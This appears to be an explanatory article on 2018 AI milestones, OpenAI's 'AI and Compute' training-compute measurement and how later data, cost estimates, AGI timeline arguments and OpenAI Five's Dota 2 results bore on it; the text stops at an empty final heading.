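# AI capabilities milestones of 2018 and how safety researchers read them

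## What happened in AI in 2018, and how fast was training compute growing?

In 2018 several AI laboratories announced systems whose methods shaped the years that followed, and OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, published a measurement of how fast the computation behind such systems was growing. The systems were all neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings until their outputs improve. The main events came in this order:

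| Month | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | OpenAI publishes "AI and Compute", its measurement of growth in computation |
| June | OpenAI publishes GPT-1, a language model that learns from ordinary text before it learns any particular task |
| August | OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, loses two matches to professionals at The International, the world championship of the video game Dota 2 |
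| October | Google researchers publish BERT, a language model that sets records on eleven language tasks |
| December | AlphaFold, from Google's sister company DeepMind, wins a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins |
| December | *Science* prints DeepMind's full paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go |

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, was then a small field, and a few people wrote most of its commentary on these events. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, summarised new work each week in the Alignment Newsletter. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, kept pages on trends in computing. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, research fellows at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each replied to OpenAI's measurement, and a forum post of March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, assessed both replies. Some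 safety researchers also worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had led the safety team there, wrote "AI and Compute" with Danny Hernandez, and in the acknowledgements they thanked Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, and Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI safety researcher.

These people most wanted to know about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. A person's "timelines" are their estimates of when AGI will arrive. OpenAI's measurement seemed directly relevant to timelines, but its readers drew opposite conclusions from it.

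### How OpenAI made the measurement

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. This training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Amodei and Hernandez argued that it was more likely than the speed of a single chip or the size of the biggest data centre to track how powerful the best models were.

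OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations in total. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit multiplies a rate by a time. OpenAI counted additions and multiplications as separate operations and tried to estimate how many operations the hardware actually performed, which is well below its theoretical peak.

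The chart covers about fifteen systems. To be included, a result had to be well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and come with enough published detail to estimate that compute.

When a paper fully described its network, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations used in training. They took the number of multiply-and-add steps the network needs to process one example and doubled it, because each step is two operations. They then multiplied by three, because the pass that corrects the network's settings takes about twice as much computation as the pass that produces an answer. Finally, they multiplied by the number of training examples and the number of times training went through them. For ResNet, an image-recognition network, this gives 11.4 billion steps × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 128 rounds, or roughly 10^19 operations (about 0.12 petaflop/s-days).

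Where a paper said too little for that, they worked from the hardware. Training ran on GPUs, graphics chips that do many simple calculations at once, and papers often mention how many GPUs ran and for how long. Chips never reach their rated speed in practice, so the authors assumed a utilisation, usually 33%. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012 with which the chart begins, trained for five to six days on two GPUs rated at 0.00158 petaflop/s each:

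2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

(The exact product is nearer 0.0057; OpenAI rounded along the way.) AlexNet's paper also gives enough detail for counting operations, which yields 0.0054. OpenAI ran both methods on several other systems as a check:

| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | GPU time (petaflop/s-days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
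| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automatic design of networks | 22 | 31 |

The worst disagreement is about 40%, comfortably inside the error that the authors allowed themselves, a factor of two to three.

At the other end of the chart stands AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives its training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. The rest is division:

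1,860 ÷ 0.0058 ≈ 320,000, which is about 18.3 doublings

61 months (September 2012 to October 2017) ÷ 18.3 ≈ 3.3 months per doubling

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time comes from fitting a line to all the data points, so it differs slightly from a calculation that uses only the first and last.

An error in any one estimate would have little effect on the calculated growth rate. Even if the AlexNet figure were three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero figure three times too high, the rise would shrink to about 36,000-fold, or 15 doublings, and the doubling time would lengthen only to about four months. The rate depends much more on which systems are included, especially which one is the latest.

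The choice also left out much important research. OpenAI listed several influential results that had needed very little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design used in both GPT-1 and BERT. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

### Why compute grew, and what OpenAI concluded

Before 2012, researchers seldom trained neural networks on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most of the charted results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. Adding more chips brought diminishing returns until 2016 and 2017, when researchers found ways to split the work across many more chips, and specialised chips such as Google's TPUs became available. Better chips explain part of the rise, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel,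 and to a willingness to pay for them.

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to eventually stop the growth in the number of chips, and physics to stop the gains in efficiency, but they thought both limits were some way off. The largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Most neural-network computing still went into running finished models, so companies had many chips they could switch to training, and many start-ups were designing chips for AI. For these reasons, they thought the trend might well last several more years.

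The post says it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but it does not predict that the trend will continue. It says past trends cannot show how long the growth will last or what will happen while it does, and notes that massive compute sometimes just exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. It still argues that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability makes it critical to start work on safety and malicious use immediately.

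Two numbers in the post later changed. The day after publication, AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quoted the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling for Moore's law, the long-running growth in what computer chips can do. The current text has 3.4 months and two years. The first change is only rounding, since the original caption, which AI Impacts also copied, gave the fitted value as 3.43 months. The second makes the contrast starker, because an 18-month doubling would have produced a 12-fold increase over the same period, while a two-year doubling produces a 7-fold one. Writers who cited the post early, including Carey, use 3.5 months.

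In November 2019 Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI published an addendum that extended the chart back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. From then until 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, in step with Moore's law. AI's booms and "winters" are hardly visible in the data. The older points are rough, and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude, but errors of that size could not hide the change in growth rate around 2012. The team ended by advising governments to consider more funding for academic research, since some kinds of AI work were becoming too expensive for universities.

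### Did the trend hold?

Training compute did not keep growing, at least not at its earlier speed. None of the 2018 systems in the chronology used more than AlphaGo Zero. The slowdown was hard to see from outside for a while, and in March 2019 *On AI and Compute* assumed, for lack of good data, that the trend had more or less continued.

Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added estimates for newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that record training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the previous three years. AlphaFold was important but had used only about 10^20 operations, a little over one petaflop/s-day. Returning to OpenAI's trend line in early 2021 would have required an experiment with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Lyzhov estimated that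 such a run would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

These estimates are uncertain. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, an earlier calculation gave 2.4 × 10^24 operations, which would have kept growth roughly on trend. Lyzhov's estimate was 2 × 10^23, which a reader then corrected to 6 × 10^22. The estimates differed on how many copies of the program DeepMind trained, on how many chips, and for how long. But the later figures are based on DeepMind's full paper rather than a loosely worded blog post, and larger studies have also found the slowdown.

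*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected data on 123 systems, many more than any earlier study. In these data, training compute doubled every 3.7 months over the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero's first appearance in December 2017, so OpenAI had measured that period correctly. Over the whole span from 2012 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months.

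Much of the difference comes from a group of systems that used unusually large amounts of training compute, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. When Sevilla and colleagues excluded that group, the doubling time for OpenAI's period rose from 3.7 to 4.5 months, so yearly growth fell from about 9.5 times to about 6.4 times. Compute within the group, which had only seven systems up to the end of 2017, doubled every three months. After that, compute for the systems that used the most doubled only about every nine months. The AlphaGo programs therefore steepened the trend when they were the latest systems in the data, and made later growth look slow by comparison.

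This could mean that a single trend slowed down after 2017, or that companies with large budgets had started a second, higher trend beside the ordinary one and OpenAI had mixed the two. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second reading, partly because spending on the largest systems had jumped sharply, but they are not confident in it. The samples are small, the error ranges for the 3.7- and 4.5-month estimates overlap heavily, and they first drew the line between "large-scale" and other systems by eye. They say OpenAI Five could reasonably go on either side.

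Several members of that team later founded Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of training compute. Using three times as much data, running to May 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* again found a slowdown around 2018 among systems that ranked in the top ten for compute when they were released. After the slowdown, compute for these systems grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. That figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master; including them lowers it to 3.3. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that before 2018 researchers had been catching up with existing hardware, and that going beyond about 10^22 operations then required large dedicated clusters.

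Growth since then has been slower than OpenAI's line but still very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its update of November 2026, the compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In OpenAI's unit, the path from AlexNet looks like this:

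| System | Date | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0058 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 3,500 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 230,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5.8 million |

Grok 4 used roughly 3,000 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, a doubling every eight months. A doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied the record by about 170 million over the same period. Growth was also slower than Epoch's figure of one doubling every 5.2 months, and much of that difference comes from the years after 2017, when the record was flat. Language models started well below the game-playing systems, caught up around 2020, and have led since.

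Even the recent growth has been uneven. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in late 2025 that GPT-5 had used less compute for pre-training than its predecessor. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of unlabelled data. Following the pattern of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10^27 operations and used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning offered comparable gains with far less compute.

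The true record may now be higher than Grok 4's, but developers rarely publish enough information to be sure. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an outside estimate of about 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The estimate uses the same method as the calculation for AlexNet, which was trained on two chips, and assumes about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, three months of training and 40% utilisation.

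## Did fast compute growth mean that AGI was near or far?

On 26 June 2018, the month after OpenAI published its measurement, its co-founder and chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, cited it at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives as a reason to think AGI might come early. He said that AI rests on data, computing power and algorithms. Data was becoming less of an obstacle, because new systems could learn from unlabelled books. Compute was growing at the pace OpenAI had measured, and the company expected this to continue for five more years with hardware that already worked. Brockman did not know whether this growth, plus some improvement in algorithms, would be enough for AGI, but he argued that nobody could confidently rule it out.

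Timothy Persons of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had just told the same hearing that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it came at all. When Congressman Daniel Lipinski asked why the two men disagreed, Brockman pointed out that compute had grown much faster than Moore's law. Persons replied that human intelligence is very hard to imitate, especially because nobody has properly defined it.

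Brockman's confidence varied. In his written testimony, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018), he expected the trend to continue but predicted only "substantial increases in compute each year" for five years, without giving a rate, and called it unwise to be too confident in either direction. In an interview before the hearing, VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), he said that everything the field had built used simple ideas, and that nobody yet knew whether they were the right ones. Still, his view had shifted since 2016, when he told the Senate that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, as Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later recalled.

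Shah's first reaction, in May 2018, was similar. He already knew that compute was growing fast, but he thought six years of growth at that pace was huge and saw no reason for the growth to stop. He was curious what reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success) could do on other problems with as much compute as AlphaGo had used.

The forecast about compute failed badly. Doubling every 3.5 months for five years means 17 doublings, which would have raised the record from AlphaGo Zero's level to about 270 million petaflop/s-days by mid-2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used less than a thousandth of that, and even Grok 4 used less than a fortieth. Brockman's claim about AGI is harder to judge because he only declined to rule it out.

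### Could anyone afford the trend?

Two weeks after the hearing, Carey worked out how long anyone could keep paying for such fast compute growth. He started from a rough cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including trial runs. Renting the chips for the final run at Google's public prices would have cost $35 million, but he guessed that Google itself paid about a tenth of that.

Doubling every 3.5 months means growing tenfold every 0.969 years, or 1.032 tenfold rises a year. Chips were meanwhile getting cheaper, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years depending on which stretch of price history one trusts. Subtracting one from the other gives the growth in cost:

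Prices fall slowly: 1.032 − 1/12 = 0.949 tenfold rises a year, or one every 1.05 years

Prices fall quickly: 1.032 − 1/4 = 0.782 tenfold rises a year, or one every 1.28 years

Carey's published figures are 1.1 and 1.4 years, because a footnote uses 0.969 as if it were the number of tenfold rises per year. Correcting this brings all his deadlines forward a little:

| Most that anyone would spend on one experiment | Carey's figure (years) | Corrected (years) |
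| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| $200 billion, if special chips also made compute 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

It still follows that the trend had to end within about 3.5 to 10 years. It could have lasted much longer only if the economy had also grown tenfold a year. Carey called Brockman's five-year forecast bold, because companies would have dropped out by then and the government could have sustained the trend for at most another year.

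In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise with newer data. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the cost of one model would have passed US GDP in June 2026. Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, this would have happened only 11 months later. Chips would have run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 one model would have needed every data-centre GPU in the world for three years.

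Compute growth slowed almost at once, while the largest runs still cost roughly $10 million. This doesn't contradict Carey, who had presented his dates as upper limits, but the ceiling he calculated can't have caused the slowdown.

Carey's price range has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, or roughly $84 per petaflop/s-day. For AlphaGo Zero, Carey's $10 million figure works out to about $5,400 per petaflop/s-day, and his $3 million estimate for the final run alone works out to about $1,600. The price therefore fell by a factor of between 19 and 64 in under eight years, which is within the range of 4 to 87 that his assumptions allow.

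No developer has published the cost of a 2026 training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026, still puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but that covers much more than one training run.

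So Carey's question is still open, though the dates have moved later. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that rate from Grok 4, a single training run would cost $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in 2030. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. For now, Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be what limits compute growth.

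### Compute milestones

Carey's second calculation pointed the other way. The trend couldn't last indefinitely, but it might last long enough to reach a compute milestone, an amount of training compute that might be enough for AGI. He took three such milestones from biology and Go.

The first is a human childhood. Suppose an AI learns as efficiently as a person, from similar data and with similar built-in knowledge. Then the compute needed to simulate a brain for 18 years should let it learn what an 18-year-old can do. Carey's middle estimate for simulating a brain was 10^18 operations per second, enough to model the electrical behaviour of each neuron:

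10^18 operations per second × 18 years ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 operations, or about 7 million petaflop/s-days

But AI systems learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour a game. Carey's second milestone is therefore to run the simulated brain for 300 years. The third is to simulate the evolution of nervous systems, with 10^25 neurons running for a billion years.

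| Milestone | Petaflop/s-days | When the trend would reach it, from mid-2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Childhood, lowest brain estimate | 200 | Already passed |
| Childhood, middle estimate | 7 million | 3.5 years |
| 300 years of Go, middle estimate | 100 million | 4.6 years |
| Childhood, highest estimate (simulating the brain's chemistry) | 7 × 10^13 | Not before the money runs out |
| Brain evolution | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 | Not before the money runs out |

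The corrected calculation matters more here. If chip prices fell slowly, a $20 billion experiment would have used about 7.3 million petaflop/s-days rather than Carey's 13 million, barely enough for a private company to reach the childhood milestone.

Carey guessed that AGI would need much less compute than brain evolution, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm. He couldn't say whether it would need more or less than the 300-year milestone. It might need more, because general intelligence should take more examples to learn than Go does. But it might need less, because the original AlphaGo, which began by studying human games, had needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero, and because simulating a brain may take far more computation than the brain itself performs.

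He also proposed a test that needs no neuroscience, which is to ask whether AGI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero is to AlexNet. Anyone who thinks the remaining gap is bigger should expect AGI to be more than six years away. The test was crude but sensible, since nobody had built AGI by 2024. Compute still hasn't grown by the same factor again since AlphaGo Zero. Grok 4 used about a hundredth of the compute that would require.

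A training run probably first passed 5.7 × 10^26 operations in 2026, about four years later than the trend implied. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, which is close enough to the 5.7 × 10^26 milestone that it may have passed it, given the error in the estimate. Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Even if this outside estimate is twice the true figure, the model passed the milestone. The 300-year milestone, at about 9 × 10^27 operations, has not yet been reached.

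### Fast growth as bad news

In December 2018, Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that most readers had drawn the wrong lesson. He reasoned that if compute had grown faster than people realised, they had been overestimating how much progress each increase in compute produced and how long the growth could last. If compute was a main driver of progress, progress would soon slow, with AI still disappointingly far from AGI.

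Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law would have counted fewer than four doublings between 2012 and 2018, when there were really about 18. The achievements were the same either way, so each doubling had contributed only about a fifth as much progress as that person thought.

Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people reason the same way about other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research and discover drugs no faster, nobody takes the spending as a sign of imminent breakthroughs. AI might be different, but someone would have to explain why. He also pointed out that OpenAI had measured only the best-funded projects. If progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, the chart implies little about the future.

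Garfinkel did see how someone might defend short timelines. They could estimate the compute that AGI needs without looking at current progress, predict that it will be available before growth stops, and argue that having it would be nearly enough to build AGI. He doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. Even if someone did, OpenAI's data would mostly shorten the timelines of people who already accepted the argument, perhaps from ten years to five.

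Shah thought that the disagreement depended on how a person forecasts. For someone who waits for a compute milestone, faster growth brings AGI nearer. Carey's childhood milestone was about 12 doublings beyond AlphaGo Zero, which would take 18 years at an 18-month doubling time and 3.5 years at OpenAI's. Someone who instead extrapolates from what AI can do doesn't use compute in their forecast, so the chart should hardly change their timelines. Any change should be toward longer timelines, for Garfinkel's reasons. This seems right, and it explains how careful people could update in opposite directions on the same chart.

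*On AI and Compute* tried to counter Garfinkel's argument with the equation capability = compute × algorithms. If compute turns out to be higher than we thought, then either our algorithms are worse or our systems are more capable than we thought. Garfinkel had concluded that the algorithms were worse. *On AI and Compute* agreed that this was the natural conclusion, but argued that nobody can measure capability precisely, which leaves room to revise our estimate of it upwards. A commenter then asked what would follow if we did know which level of capability counted as human. The author conceded that Garfinkel would then be right, provided that people had already known roughly where AI stood and how fast it was advancing, which brought both sides to Shah's distinction.

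The post's case against Carey was stronger. The compute needed to simulate every neuron is a poor guide to how much useful computation a brain does, so the post's author preferred estimates that compare parts of the brain with software doing the same job. At 10^16 operations per second, a childhood takes roughly 10^25 operations, a hundred times fewer than Carey's middle estimate implies. The author expected a project of that size within five years of March 2019, even if compute growth slowed. GPT-4, released four years later, used about twice that amount. The author also warned that such a project might not match a person until algorithms improved.

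Garfinkel was right that the growth couldn't last, and it was already slowing when he wrote, but the disappointment he expected didn't follow. One reason is that the compute used for language models kept rising quickly while the record for compute across all AI systems stayed the same. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute.

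GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people, according to Transformer. But developers found other ways to use compute to improve models, above all by training them to reason step by step. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd observes that the faster trend began in early 2024, when people were saying that pre-training had hit a wall.

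None of this refutes Garfinkel's warning about what happens when compute growth stops. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the experiments that improve algorithms also require compute. If so, slower compute growth would slow AI agents' progress too.

### Was compute the bottleneck at all?

All of these arguments assume that compute matters a great deal. Also in December 2018, a forum writer called Kythe questioned that assumption in *Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth*. Kythe argued that researchers would use compute more carefully if they were short of it.

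The best evidence came from DAWNBench, a Stanford contest to train networks quickly and cheaply. The first entry for a standard image-recognition task took 10 days and cost $1,112. Within a year, a team from the small research group fast.ai had cut that to 18 minutes for $35, or 30 minutes for $14. Some of the speedup came from more and better chips, but even on a single Google TPU the time fell from over 12 hours to under 3. The techniques were mostly known already, but they took engineering effort that most researchers hadn't bothered to make. Many researchers still chose their training settings by trying every combination on a grid, although more efficient search methods existed.

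Kythe also doubted that all the relevant hardware would keep improving. Specialised AI chips had brought a large one-time gain. Reinforcement learning often needs simulations that run on ordinary processors, whose prices were falling slowly. Memory was another frequent limit.

Shah replied that academics wasted compute because they were testing new ideas, which can be done on small problems. The claim that compute is the bottleneck applies to large unsolved problems attacked with general methods. Image recognition was no longer such a problem, since it needed about ten thousand times less compute than AlphaGo. Another commenter argued that if people know the tricks and don't use them, buying more compute must be cheaper than the engineering. Compute would then be a substitute for effort, and could still drive progress.

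Better measurements came in 2020, when Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published *AI and Efficiency*. They measured algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. By 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet than it had in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost only 11-fold. Other tasks improved faster over shorter periods:

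| Newer system | Older system it matched or beat | Saving in training compute | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Seq2Seq (translation) | 61-fold | 3 years |
| AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero | 8-fold | 1 year |
| OpenAI Five Rerun | OpenAI Five | 5-fold | 3 months |

Kythe was therefore right that ideas and engineering were achieving a lot. But over the period of OpenAI's original chart, efficiency on the AlexNet task rose about 25-fold, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. The combined gain is 7.5-million-fold, and compute accounts for about four-fifths of the doublings. That split is rough because the efficiency figure comes from one task, and because Hernandez and Brown thought that making something possible for the first time usually takes more new ideas than reducing the compute it needs afterwards.

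Better algorithms and more compute may also complement each other. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* looks at DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a strong model with relatively little compute. Although the company was short of chips, its most valuable innovations were ones that work best at large scale.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used Carey's sort of calculation in a much more detailed forecast. Her draft report on "biological anchors" estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For her versions of Carey's childhood and evolution milestones, she estimated that a brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing to adulthood, hundreds of times fewer than Carey's figure, and that evolution performed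 about 10^41. She put most of the weight on estimates between these two, for training a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain. She then projected chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

Cotra was attempting an argument that Garfinkel had considered very hard to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, made the best-known criticism of it in 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had reasoned similarly to Cotra in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's estimates spanned many orders of magnitude, and defenders replied that such a wide range was still better than a guess.

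In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate research would be transformative enough, which was a less demanding standard than her previous one. She had also seen larger models keep improving, sometimes faster than she expected, which is the kind of evidence Shah's second forecaster relies on.

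## What did OpenAI Five and AlphaZero show about scaling up existing methods?

The compute-based forecasts all assumed that existing methods would solve harder problems with more compute. Dota 2 was a good test of this assumption because OpenAI had chosen the game believing that existing methods would fail at it.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so its players have to infer what the other side is doing. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame. OpenAI's *OpenAI Five* (2018), the announcement of 25 June, compared the game with chess and Go:

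| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves in a game | under 40 | under 150 | 20,000 |
| Actions available at each move, on average | 35 | 250 | about 1,000 |
| Values that describe what the player can see | about 70 | about 400 | 20,000 |

The number of moves worried researchers most. A reinforcement-learning system has to work out which of its actions led to a reward, and in Dota an early decision may bring a reward only thousands of moves later. Most researchers, including OpenAI's own, thought solving this problem would require new ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals for another.

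### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI used none of those ideas. Each hero had its own LSTM, a standard kind of neural network that carries memory from one moment to the next. The five networks could not send each other messages, but each received everything the team could see. OpenAI trained them with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how much a single update can change the system's behaviour.

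OpenAI Five got all its experience from self-play. It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions, which kept it from settling into a narrow strategy. In the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly, but after several days they were using basic human strategies.

One win or loss after 20,000 moves is very little feedback, so OpenAI added "shaped" rewards for things that human players also track, such as wealth, kills and deaths. In a simpler one-against-one version of the game, training with a reward only for the final result was about ten times slower and reached a lower level of skill. OpenAI at first trained each hero mostly on its own rewards, then gradually shifted the weight to the team's average.

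The system also had to care about the distant future. In reinforcement learning, a reward loses value for each move of delay, through multiplication by a number γ slightly below 1. A reward's value therefore halves after about 0.693 ÷ (1 − γ) moves, and one move in Dota takes 0.133 seconds:

γ = 0.998: 347 moves, or 46 seconds

γ = 0.9997: 2,310 moves, or about five minutes

OpenAI moved from the first setting to the second during training. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

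OpenAI Five used 256 GPUs to adjust its networks and 128,000 CPU cores to run the game. OpenAI said the system played 180 years of Dota a day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) also gave a total of 900 years, which counts the experience of each of the five heroes separately. Shah divided the 900 years among the CPU cores and concluded that each ran Dota about 2.6 times faster than real time, but this counts every game five times. Using 180 years instead gives about half real-time speed, which matches what *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) later reported for the finished system.

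### From the August defeats to the world champions

| Date | Opponents | Conditions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 August 2018 | Five players from the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally | 18 heroes; five invulnerable couriers per team | Won two games, lost the third |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | One mortal courier per team; a third party chose the heroes | Lost both |
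| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 17 of the game's 117 heroes | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | 3,193 teams from the public | Same 17 heroes | Won 7,215 of 7,257 games |

The choice of heroes largely decided the August benchmark. OpenAI had trained the networks to estimate their chance of winning, and a conventional search program used these estimates to compare all 11 million possible line-ups. According to *OpenAI Five Benchmark* (2018), the system estimated a 95% chance of winning the first game and 76% the second, and won each in under 25 minutes. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the system, which estimated a 2.9% chance of winning and lost after 36 minutes.

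At The International, 17 days later, the games lasted about 51 and 45 minutes. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reported that the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both. The opponents were much stronger than before, and OpenAI had removed the last major restriction, the use of five invulnerable couriers. Couriers bring items to the heroes, and these five had supplied constant healing that let the system keep attacking. The system had trained with a single courier for only six days. OpenAI didn't blame the new rule, but said the system needed more training, bug fixes and less hand-written logic.

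Shah had already seen a possible weakness on 5 August. OpenAI Five won far more fights, but the human team spread out to collect resources and stayed about level in wealth for most of the early game. He guessed that professionals would beat the system if they could let it take over for them just during fights. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* described a similar problem in the defeats, where the bots kept killing heroes who mattered little and both human teams found ways to trap them. Berner and colleagues also wrote that early versions favoured big fights over gathering resources. They won quickly if they got ahead, and otherwise often lost after more than 45 minutes.

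More training mostly fixed this. OpenAI's *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (2019) attributed the later victory to eight times as much training compute. The total was 770±50 petaflop/s-days, less than half of AlphaGo Zero's. OpenAI first reported 190 petaflop/s-days for the August benchmark, which is the figure Shah quoted, but corrected it to 35 in April 2019.

More compute didn't extend OpenAI Five to all 117 heroes. OpenAI tried training with up to 25, but the system learned the new ones too slowly to reach professional level in time. Irpan (2019) pointed out that the search over line-ups would also fail with the full game. There are 9.8 million combinations with 17 heroes, and the same formula gives about 4.5 × 10^16 with all 117.

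Engineering mattered too. In small experiments, using each piece of training data two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using data only a few minutes old slowed it considerably. Berner and colleagues concluded that good data mattered even more than compute, at least early in training. They had changed the system more than twenty times during the ten months, each time carrying over what it had learned. When they trained a new copy from scratch with the final design, it needed only 150 petaflop/s-days and beat the old one in over 98% of games. Hernandez and Brown counted this fivefold reduction in compute as algorithmic efficiency, but much of it came from knowing the right design at the start.

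### What safety researchers made of it

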